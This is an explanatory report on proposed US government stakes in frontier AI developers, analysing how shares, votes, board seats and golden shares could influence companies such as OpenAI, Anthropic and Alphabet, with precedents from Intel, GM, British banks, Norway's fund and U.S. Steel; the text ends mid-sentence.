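# Government shareholdings in AI companies: effects on corporate behaviour and on competition

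## What stakes in AI companies have been proposed?

A government that holds shares in a company has a claim on its profits and often a vote on its decisions. States have owned parts of railways, oil companies, banks and airlines for generations. In 2026 American politicians and executives began seriously discussing government stakes in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

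OpenAI discussed giving the federal government 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to take 50% of the largest AI companies. President Donald Trump said more than once that he might want stakes in them, without naming a size or a price. By early December 2026 nobody had reported a completed deal with any frontier developer.

The Trump administration was already buying stakes in other industries. In early June, the Cato Institute, a think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By 1 December, Cato's count was 41 (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Many of the 41 make chips or mine critical minerals.

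### Shares, votes and warrants

A stake is a holding of shares in a company, measured as a percentage of all the company's shares. Ordinary shares carry a claim on profits, so an owner of 5% receives 5% of any dividends the company pays. Voting shares also let their owner vote on who sits on the board of directors and on major decisions such as a merger, which non-voting shares do not.

The percentage of a company that a shareholder owns is, on its own, a poor guide to the shareholder's power. Many technology companies issue several classes of share with different voting rights. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of its votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of share, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit owns 26% of the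 stock and can appoint every director, so the government could own 5% of the company, votes included, and not choose a single board member.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified company decisions, regardless of what the share is worth. The federal government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. If that price is $10, the holder can buy at $10 when the shares are worth $30, and can choose not to buy if they fall to $5. The Department of Energy took warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas, which develops lithium deposits, in return for letting the company defer loan payments.

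A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. Norway's fund, built from its oil wealth, is now worth more than $2 trillion. OpenAI and Sanders both want such a fund to hold the AI shares, but they differ greatly on what it should do.

### OpenAI's 5%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested government stakes to the Trump administration in early 2025, well before the idea became public, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a syndicated report on ArcaMax. His proposal included AI companies donating shares to start a common fund. OpenAI published a version of the idea in April 2026, in a policy paper that called for a "public wealth fund". Axios reported in *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* that industry supporters had in mind stakes of between 1% and 5%.

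The 5% figure became public on 2 July, when the *Financial Times* reported it, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to a Reuters summary carried by CTV News, leading American AI companies would each put 5% of their equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that was seeded with oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions.

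Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which would make a 5% stake worth about $42.6 billion. At the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking by the autumn, the stake would be worth $70 billion. Either sum is modest when divided among some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution at the March valuation would yield about $2.1 billion annually, or roughly $6 a person.

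A larger payout would need the other companies to take part, and it was unclear whether they would agree. "Leading" AI firms would presumably include Anthropic, Google and Meta. A 5% stake in Google or Meta would also be a 5% stake in a very large advertising business, and the Reuters summary does not say whether the plan would include that business. It also does not say whether the government's shares would carry votes or who would run the fund.

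People in the industry disagree about OpenAI's motives. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, described the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over the risks of AI models and over who shares in the profits. Anonymous sources in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) were more critical, and one thought OpenAI wanted enough government support to make sure it did not go bankrupt. Some of these sources may well work for competitors, so their reading deserves less weight, but the possibility of a rescue matters to anyone who lends to OpenAI or competes with it.

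Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake in OpenAI before the company listed its shares might calm investors about American regulation. He said other countries would then ask for similar arrangements as a condition of market access.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders announced his plan in early June in a *New York Times* op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and introduced the bill on 18 June. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies already over the threshold would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and others within 90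 days of crossing it. Companies with other lines of business must also separate them from their AI operations within 90 days.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Besides the chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, the management of large funds, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Its mandate would cover worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not maximising returns.

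Control is a central purpose of the bill. The commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and Sanders said that Americans must be able to "slow it down". Exactly half the votes would be enough to block any motion that needs a majority, but not to pass one alone. In the op-ed, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The official summary does not provide for board seats, so they are better treated as his stated aim than as a settled term.

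If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, the fund owns a third of the company. To own half, it needs 100 new shares, or 50 that existing shareholders give up. Sanders's office describes the result as 50% ownership, so it evidently intends the fund to own half. Under the summary, companies must also pay "in exact proportion of the outstanding equity interests", which seems to mean half of every class of shares. If so, Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes would fall from 61% to about 30%.

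Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* explains that the fund could not sell its holdings. Sanders said that the money would come from dividends, but conceded that many AI companies make no profit. Because other shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive its $350 billion. OpenAI's internal documents project a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, who cites The Information. At least at first, nearly all the money would have to come from established, profitable companies.

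The plan's critics also include David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who called it nationalisation and argued that it would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

### What Trump has said

A reporter raised the subject with Trump on Air Force One on 5 June 2026. Trump first talked about Intel, the chipmaker in which the government had taken a stake of about 10% the year before. Later he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (transcript in Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 6.5.26*, 2026). He said he had spoken with all the companies and that they would probably come to the White House the following week. When asked whether Americans would receive dividends, he said "We'll see."

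Four days later the Washington Examiner reported that no such meeting was scheduled and that his remarks had surprised several of the companies. A person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government said the company had not entered "any conversations around equity". In July a source told Reuters the same thing, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

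Trump returned to the idea in an interview with *TIME* on 28 September. He said he would not nationalise the AI companies, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports the exchange and adds that both the administration and Anthropic had denied discussing a stake in the company. Because Trump was answering a question and set no terms, his words are good evidence that he is open to stakes but weak evidence that anyone in the White House was preparing one.

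### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October Anthropic announced it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The figure matches OpenAI's, but the shares would stay inside the company. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. The government would receive no votes or dividends.

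For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose, the board could add another 2% of the shares to the fund. If each rise is measured from the previous one, the fund could reach 11% after three rises, when the company would be worth about 3.4 times the baseline. In a blog post quoted in The New Indian Express's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, Anthropic said it might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political contributions. Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

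Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. That status makes a gift of this size easier to defend to investors, but it gives the public no way to enforce the gift. Anthropic had not yet published how it would govern the fund.

### How the government could acquire shares

The simplest way for a government to get a stake is for the company to give it newly issued shares, which reduces every other shareholder's percentage. If the gift amounts to 5% of the enlarged company, an investor with 10% drops to 9.5%. A gift is hard to distinguish from a trade when the government also regulates the company. Trump said of the Intel deal that he offered help and asked for 10% of the company in return.

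The government can also buy a stake, but the Constitution lets it spend only money that Congress has appropriated. It got its Intel stake by converting grants that Congress had already funded, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious equivalent grants to convert. A stake could also be too expensive. By February 2026 the government had committed about $10 billion to all its stakes together, according to a think-tank tally cited by CBS News, and 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation would cost more than four times as much.

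Sanders proposes a tax payable in shares, which only Congress can levy. Shareholders would very likely argue in court that a tax of half a company's shares amounts to a seizure without payment.

Compulsory purchase is the most drastic option. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but the government could still gain control by taking 51% for $102 million.

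Porcaro then asks what would happen if the government took only the shares that carry control. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, a trust holds a single share that appoints a majority of the board, and a company for the founders holds another with 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim on Anthropic's profits. Porcaro argues that compensation for the two might therefore fall far below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list. He concedes that the approach would be novel, that a court might be sceptical and that engineers could leave. The amount of compensation is the least certain part of his argument, because such shares have no market price for a court to use.

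A president acting alone would face a further obstacle. In *Youngstown* in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and Porcaro expects shareholders to raise the same objection. The milder routes would probably require Congress to act as well. A company could perhaps hand over shares without new legislation, but a fund that paid dividends to every citizen would need a law. However, the administration has built its present portfolio without congressional approval, as Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News. Congress did authorise the bank rescues of 2008.

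### After the midterms

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to the introduction to CBS News' *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview* (2026). Roll Call had judged in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Republican control ends when the new Congress sits in January 2027, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Deals that the White House makes without Congress will face closer scrutiny. Some Democrats had already asked for documents on earlier stakes, and DeHaven expects the new majority to investigate them.

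The latest candidate is Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, rather than a frontier developer. Trump told the *New York Post* in late November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He had also said on CNBC that he would have "loved" to take one but worried about legal problems, including possible insider trading charges against the government. On 1 December Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately. He had not yet proposed it to Nvidia, and it was unclear how the government would acquire a stake, because Nvidia, unlike Intel, had received no grants that could be converted into shares, as The Business Times noted in *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

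## How can a shareholder change what a company does?

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board of directors manages the business and appoints the chief executive. Shareholders vote on directors and a few major decisions, but not on whether to release a new model. A government that wanted to delay or speed up a release would have to work through the board or persuade the people in charge, unless it had a special right to intervene.

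### Votes

The influence that 5% of the votes gives a shareholder depends on who holds the rest. Microsoft gives every share one vote and has no controlling shareholder. With 5%, the government would be one of its largest owners, probably behind only the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, but it would need the support of many other shareholders to win a contested board election. Small investors have sometimes won such support. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil but won three board seats because big fund managers backed some of its candidates.

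That approach cannot work at Alphabet while its founders vote together. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the shares that carry ten votes each, and they controlled 52.7% of all votes at the annual meeting in June 2026, where all ten shareholder proposals failed. According to Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the votes present. Turnout was 91.3%, so the founders had about 58% of those votes. If the government received 5% of Alphabet in one-vote shares, it would have about 4.3% of all votes, and it would have none if it received no-vote shares instead.

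Anthropic's founders are even harder to outvote. When the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, they kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters through their single Class F share. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9% of the votes. A government with 5% of Class A would therefore have about 2.5% of the votes, and the founders could outvote even a government that owned every Class A share. Issuing more shares to the government would not reduce the founders' voting power, which does not depend on how much of the company they own, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains.

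However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its independent trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Very large investors have accepted these terms. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies invested another $26 billion in non-voting shares at the listing, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO*.

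OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of the stock in October 2025. That was slightly more than the Foundation's 26% and more than five times the stake OpenAI has discussed giving the government, but it did not let Microsoft appoint any directors. The Foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy shares in it to influence who sits on its board.

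A 50% stake would matter much more. On paper, half the votes can only block motions, but in practice they can also pass them, because some shareholders never vote. If the fund in the Sanders bill held half of every class of Alphabet's shares and turnout was again 91.3%, the fund would have about 55% of the votes present and could elect the whole board. It would fall short only on matters that need a majority of all votes in existence, such as a merger or a change to the charter.

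At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the votes. To hold half the votes, the fund would also need half the voting power of the founders' Class F share, and it is not obvious how a tax could take half of a single share.

### Board seats

A director can question executives, see confidential documents and vote on who runs the company. Investors in startups usually get their seats by negotiation. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on board seats to reduce their risk. The law sets no minimum stake, so a government with something valuable to offer could ask for a seat while holding 5% of the shares, or none. But the other directors can outvote a single director, and Delaware law requires every director to serve the company rather than whoever nominated them.

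Sanders has said he wants the government to have half the seats on the board. Its directors could then refuse to approve a budget, a share issue or a new chief executive. Whether they could stop a model release depends on the company's rules. If a release needs the board's approval, a tied vote stops it. If the board has already left releases to the chief executive, the government's directors would need a majority to take that power back, and a tie would let the release go ahead. A government that wanted to slow a developer down would do better to seek a rule requiring board approval for releases than to seek one more seat.

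Choosing a majority of a company's directors can give a shareholder only indirect control over its management. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove four directors, a majority of the board, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Even if someone outside the trust obtained its share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

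A shareholder who controls a board may also be unable to enforce a decision that employees oppose. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was back as chief executive on 22 November, and only one of the old directors sat on the new board. The directors could legally dismiss him, but they could not make employees stay and work for his replacement. A government that used its directors to impose an unpopular decision would run the same risk, since rival developers would gladly hire the staff.

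### Vetoes

A golden share's power depends on which decisions it covers, however small the stake. The OpenAI Foundation already holds something close to one. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval for any change to its mission and any sale of the company or its material assets. It also needs the Foundation's approval to issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors, so the Foundation could block it from giving the government such votes. These rights belong to a special class of stock, Class N, and would remain if the Foundation's 26% stake shrank.

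That list does not mention model releases. Under the same agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board but attends its meetings as an observer.

A golden share that let the government veto model releases would give it far more power over them than owning 5% of the stock, and possibly more than owning 50%. The government could block a release without winning a board election or finding allies among other shareholders. Even the threat of a veto can be enough. In 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials brought up the government's veto.

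A shareholder can use a veto to block decisions, such as a model's release, but not to make engineers build a safer model or finish a military one sooner. A badly drafted list of the decisions covered by the veto also leaves gaps. A company barred from "releasing" a model might still use it internally or offer it to a few selected customers.

### Information, selling and informal requests

Ordinary shareholders see what a company publishes, and if the company is incorporated in Delaware, they can inspect some internal records if they show a proper purpose. A 5% owner could usually get a meeting with executives. It would need a board seat, a board observer seat or a contract to get regular access to confidential information.

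A government can get such a contract without owning shares. California's attorney general has no shares in OpenAI, but senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission, and it pays for the experts he hires to review the deal. He cannot veto the change, but the notice gives him time to go to court.

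The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained their terms because they could have objected to OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general made the Foundation's control of the board a condition of not objecting, according to Delaware News (2025). Under OpenAI's original proposal, directors would at best have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests, according to Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. Under the final terms, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On those questions, the board could not consider a government shareholder's argument that a faster release would raise profits.

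An unhappy shareholder can also threaten to sell. A large sale pushes down the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and cuts the pay of executives who receive shares. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has a salary of $2 million. His 2026 award, which covers three years, includes Alphabet stock with a target value of $210 million, and $126 million of that depends on how the shares perform against those of other large companies, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

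A government with 5% of a frontier developer would find it awkward to carry out a threat to sell. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic's outstanding shares was worth about $55 billion, roughly two thirds of what the company raised in the largest listing on record. Selling that much quickly would lower the price the government received. Anthropic also barred holders of more than 0.5% from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, and the Sanders fund could never sell. The threat works best on a company that needs new money. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to The Tech Portal, so a falling share price would hurt it more than it would hurt a company that pays for its computing out of profits.

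The government can also ask a company to change what it does. It can do this without owning shares, because it already buys from these companies and regulates them. An executive who gets a call from the Commerce Secretary may not know whether the government is asking as an owner, a customer or a regulator, but has reasons to help in each case. The company may still refuse, particularly if complying would be expensive.

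### Who pays when a government asks

*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) models this kind of bargaining between a politician and a manager who looks after the private shareholders. The politician wants the company to hire workers it does not need, which costs the company money but helps him politically.

The economists' main step was to separate control of the decision from the right to the profits. In a traditional state company, the politician controls the decision and the Treasury owns most of the profits. In a heavily regulated private company, the politician still controls the decision, but private investors own the profits. The state can also hand control to managers and keep the profits, or give up both.

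Let α be the fraction of profits that belongs to private owners. If a request costs the company an amount C and the government pays nothing in return, private owners bear αC and the Treasury bears (1 − α)C. For a request that costs $1 billion:

| Government's stake | Cost to private owners | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a golden share | $1 billion | $0 |
| 5% | $950 million | $50 million |
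| 50% | $500 million | $500 million |

If managers act for the private owners and are free to refuse a government request, the size of the government's stake should not change their decision. Suppose the request would cost the company $1 billion, and the government offers a contract that would bring in $900 million in profit. The company would be $100 million worse off overall. Private owners would lose $95 million if the government held 5% and $50 million if it held half, so the managers should refuse in both cases. If the contract would bring in $1.1 billion in profit, private owners would gain in both cases, so the managers should accept. Shleifer and Vishny prove more generally that when managers have control and nobody pays bribes, the division of profits does not affect what the company does.

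The result changes when the government cannot compensate the company openly. Voters may accept a subsidy that saves a failing factory but resent one that enriches the owners of a profitable business. Shleifer and Vishny call this limit a "decency" constraint. Managers of a very profitable company with mostly private owners then refuse a politician's request, because he cannot pay them enough to cover the loss from complying. A larger state stake weakens their resistance, since more of the loss falls on the Treasury. If the same holds for AI, a 5% stake would barely reduce Alphabet's willingness to refuse, while a 50% stake would reduce it considerably. OpenAI expects to lose money in 2026, so the government could subsidise it with less embarrassment and would find it easier to bargain with at any level of state ownership.

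Politicians who control a company ask more of it when private investors own the profits, because those investors bear the cost. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that such politicians therefore prefer the profits to be in private hands. A golden share gives the government this kind of control, letting it stop a company from closing a plant or releasing a product while private investors bear the whole $1 billion cost. If the Treasury held a 50% stake, it would lose $500 million, which might make officials more cautious. The restraint is imperfect because officials would be spending public money rather than their own.

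The model assumes that the request is wasteful because the extra workers produce nothing. But a request to delay a dangerous AI model might be worth far more to the public than the $1 billion it costs the company. The economic model can predict who will resist such a request, but it can't show whether they are right to resist. Shleifer and Vishny drew their examples from state airlines, coal mines and steelworks, so applying their model to AI developers is a forecast.

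### Promises not to interfere

A stake is passive if its holder has no board seat and has agreed not to steer the company. Governments that buy shares often promise to leave the company alone, but they can easily break that promise when they also write the rules the company must follow. Shleifer and Vishny mention state companies in French-speaking Africa whose managers had contracts that rewarded efficiency. When the managers began to lay people off, politicians often cancelled the contracts and went back to giving orders.

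The US Treasury had more success with General Motors. It took about 61% of the carmaker in the 2009 bankruptcy, and the White House published principles for managing the shares. Under these principles, the government would set conditions at the start and then stay out of daily operations. It would put no government employees on the board, vote only on directors and major transactions, and sell as soon as practicable. By then the government had forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and it went on to choose much of the new board. After that, the Treasury largely followed the principles. They were specific enough for outsiders to spot a breach, and officials wanted to sell the shares. The Treasury sold the last of them in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

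Congress had made no such promise. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the rescue money, persuaded GM to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Later that year Congress gave a right to arbitration to dealers whom GM had dropped, and the company offered to take back more than 600 of them. A White House pledge to hold OpenAI's shares passively would likewise not bind members of Congress or the next president.

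Britain set up a separate company, UK Financial Investments, in November 2008 to manage its shares in rescued banks commercially and at arm's length from ministers. But the Treasury owned the company outright and went on dealing with the banks directly. In early 2009 Royal Bank of Scotland agreed to lend an extra £25 billion over the following year in return for state insurance of its bad loans. In January 2012 its chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million that the bank's board had approved, after Labour threatened to force a Commons vote on it. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the arm's-length arrangement was largely a pretence and recommended abolishing the company.

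The British promise was harder to keep than the American one. Ministers had rescued the banks partly to keep them lending, so they had a reason to interfere from the start, and they did not sell the last shares in Royal Bank of Scotland, by then called NatWest, until 2025. A government that took shares in AI companies to influence safety or national security would have a similar reason to interfere, and with a permanent fund the temptation would continue indefinitely.

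Norway has a longer record of limiting political influence over the companies its fund invests in. The finance ministry sets the fund's rules and the central bank manages it. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company, and on average it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which makes a secret political instruction harder to carry out. Its votes often have no effect. In November 2025, for example, it opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla with just over 1% of the shares, and the package passed with more than 75% support.

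The fund also invests only outside Norway, so Norwegian ministers don't lose local votes if it helps to close a factory. An American fund with shares in American developers would not have this protection.

Norway's fund excludes companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 parliament suspended even these exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The government had become worried that the rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which were among its largest holdings.

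## What have companies done differently with the US government as a shareholder?

The US government holds its stakes through several departments under different laws, not through a single fund like Norway's. The most complete lists of these stakes come from think tanks. Of the 41 companies on the Cato Institute's list, 15 had closed a deal, four had closed part of one, and 22 had only announced one. Even a closed deal may have given the government only a warrant.

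The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, an online tracker, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion in July 2026. It includes investments by the government's development bank, which Cato's list omits. Cato also omits stakes in a single project, such as the Pentagon's investment in gallium production at an Alcoa refinery in Australia, because they don't give the government a share of the company itself. Both lists contain deals that could still fall through. The Commerce Department announced nine quantum computing deals in one week, and Fortune (2026) described them as closer to term sheets than to signed agreements.

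The best before-and-after evidence comes from Intel, U.S. Steel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials, which all made their deals in the summer of 2025. Companies that have only announced deals have had little time to change their behaviour.

### Intel

Intel had won most of the money before the government asked for shares. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay it up to $7.8 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The payments depended on Intel reaching milestones at plants in four states. Intel had also won about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips. By late June 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of the CHIPS money and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder.

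On 7 August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Four days later they met in the Oval Office. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) cites the notes from court documents that WIRED obtained. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms for the government's stake as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. In the court case, the shareholder Richard Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

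The government received 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company for about $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights. The shares carry votes, although Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said beforehand that they would not. The Commerce Department must cast those votes for the board's nominees and proposals, with limited exceptions. Under the terms that Intel (2025) filed with the securities regulator, the department must also spread the shares among many buyers when it sells, so it cannot easily pass a large block to a hostile investor. As written, these terms make Intel's management safer from its shareholders. Paisner objects to this and accuses the directors of taking the government's votes for themselves.

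A warrant comes closest to giving the government a veto. Intel can still sell its chip factories, but if it gives up majority control of them, the government may buy roughly another 5% of the company at $20 a share. This gives Intel a strong reason not to sell. At a market price of $100, the government could buy up to about 240.5 million shares at $80 off each, a total discount of about $19.2 billion, mostly at the other shareholders' expense.

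The grant agreement had let the government withhold money if Intel finished a factory late. The government lost most of that leverage when it paid out the remaining CHIPS money at once, and Intel's large new factory in Ohio was still behind schedule a year later.

The government did not stop Intel from cutting jobs after becoming a shareholder. In July 2025, a month before the deal, Intel said it expected to lose about 25,000 workers, according to a *New York Times* report cited in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. By the summer of 2026, Intel had shed about 15% of its workforce since the government's arrival, according to a rough estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Creating jobs was a stated aim of the CHIPS Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the administration for failing to secure the law's worker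 protections in the deal, SAN reported.

Intel's managers report to the government even though it has no contractual right to information. Tan visits Commerce officials about once a month and talks to Lutnick by phone about customers, according to Cult of Mac's account of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. 龙's Chinese account of the same investigation, *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, adds that Intel's finance chief briefs the department's head of chip policy every quarter. Officials have urged Intel to expand advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, at its New Mexico plant. Intel already considered packaging its best chance to compete with TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, so it is hard to tell whether the officials changed its plans.

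Tan also called Lutnick in August 2026 before announcing a $15 billion share sale. Lutnick approved, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026), although the sale would dilute the government's stake. Most chief executives would warn their largest shareholder about a sale that big, but the government, unlike most shareholders, can also put tariffs on the company's customers.

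### Intel's customers and share price

The biggest change may have been in how other companies treated Intel. Before the deal, some analysts wondered whether companies that wanted Trump's favour would order more Intel chips. On the Council podcast, Sebastian Mallaby recounted a *New York Times* report that Lutnick had phoned technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel the next time they needed chips.

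Several companies invested in Intel or agreed to work with it. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, put in $2 billion in August 2025. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each (Intel, 2025) and to order custom data-centre chips. SpaceX brought Intel into its chipmaking project in April 2026. Lincicome (2026), who works at Cato and opposed the government's stake from the start, writes in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the White House reportedly put pressure on both Nvidia and SpaceX.

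The government seems to have started pressing Apple to use Intel's factories before it became an Intel shareholder, which makes it harder to attribute the pressure to the stake. Cook went to Washington in August 2025 to lobby against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and Lutnick urged him to use Intel's factories, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). The government converted Intel's grants into shares later that month. The threat behind the pressure was a tariff, though owning Intel shares gave officials an extra reason to keep pushing. Apple and Intel talked for months before Trump announced an agreement in June 2026, according to Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal*, and the deal was still unconfirmed in mid-August.

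By June 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth about $67 billion, more than seven times what it had paid. Intel's shares then fell by almost 40% before mid-August. A Cato analysis that Lincicome cites found that, even after that fall, the company was worth $268 billion more than if its shares had followed the chip industry over the previous year. Lincicome attributes much of the difference to political backing, but concedes that Tan's turnaround plan has produced some results. The comparison with the industry cannot separate the effects of political backing and the turnaround plan, because both would make Intel outperform other chipmakers.

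The money had a clearer effect on Intel, whose executives said they would have had to cut investment sharply without the government's immediate payment and the cash from Nvidia and SoftBank. Intel needed the money because its business of making chips for other companies had lost $10.4 billion over four quarters. But the government could have made its payment as a grant, without taking shares.

Intel also warned investors that the deal could provoke bad reactions from employees, customers, suppliers and foreign governments, and that a new administration could undo it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt company's international sales*. Another problem, which a grant would not have created, emerged later from a patent office ruling about Tianma, a Chinese display maker. The ruling restricts patent challenges by government-controlled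 companies, and Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* reports that lawyers think rivals could use it against Intel. A footnote in the ruling allows that the percentage a government owns does not necessarily settle whether it controls a company, so Intel could argue that the restriction does not apply.

### U.S. Steel

At U.S. Steel the government has a golden share but no claim on profits. Nippon Steel of Japan needed Washington's approval to buy the company, and in June 2025 it accepted the golden share as part of the price. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares. According to the summary that Lutnick published at the time, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to:

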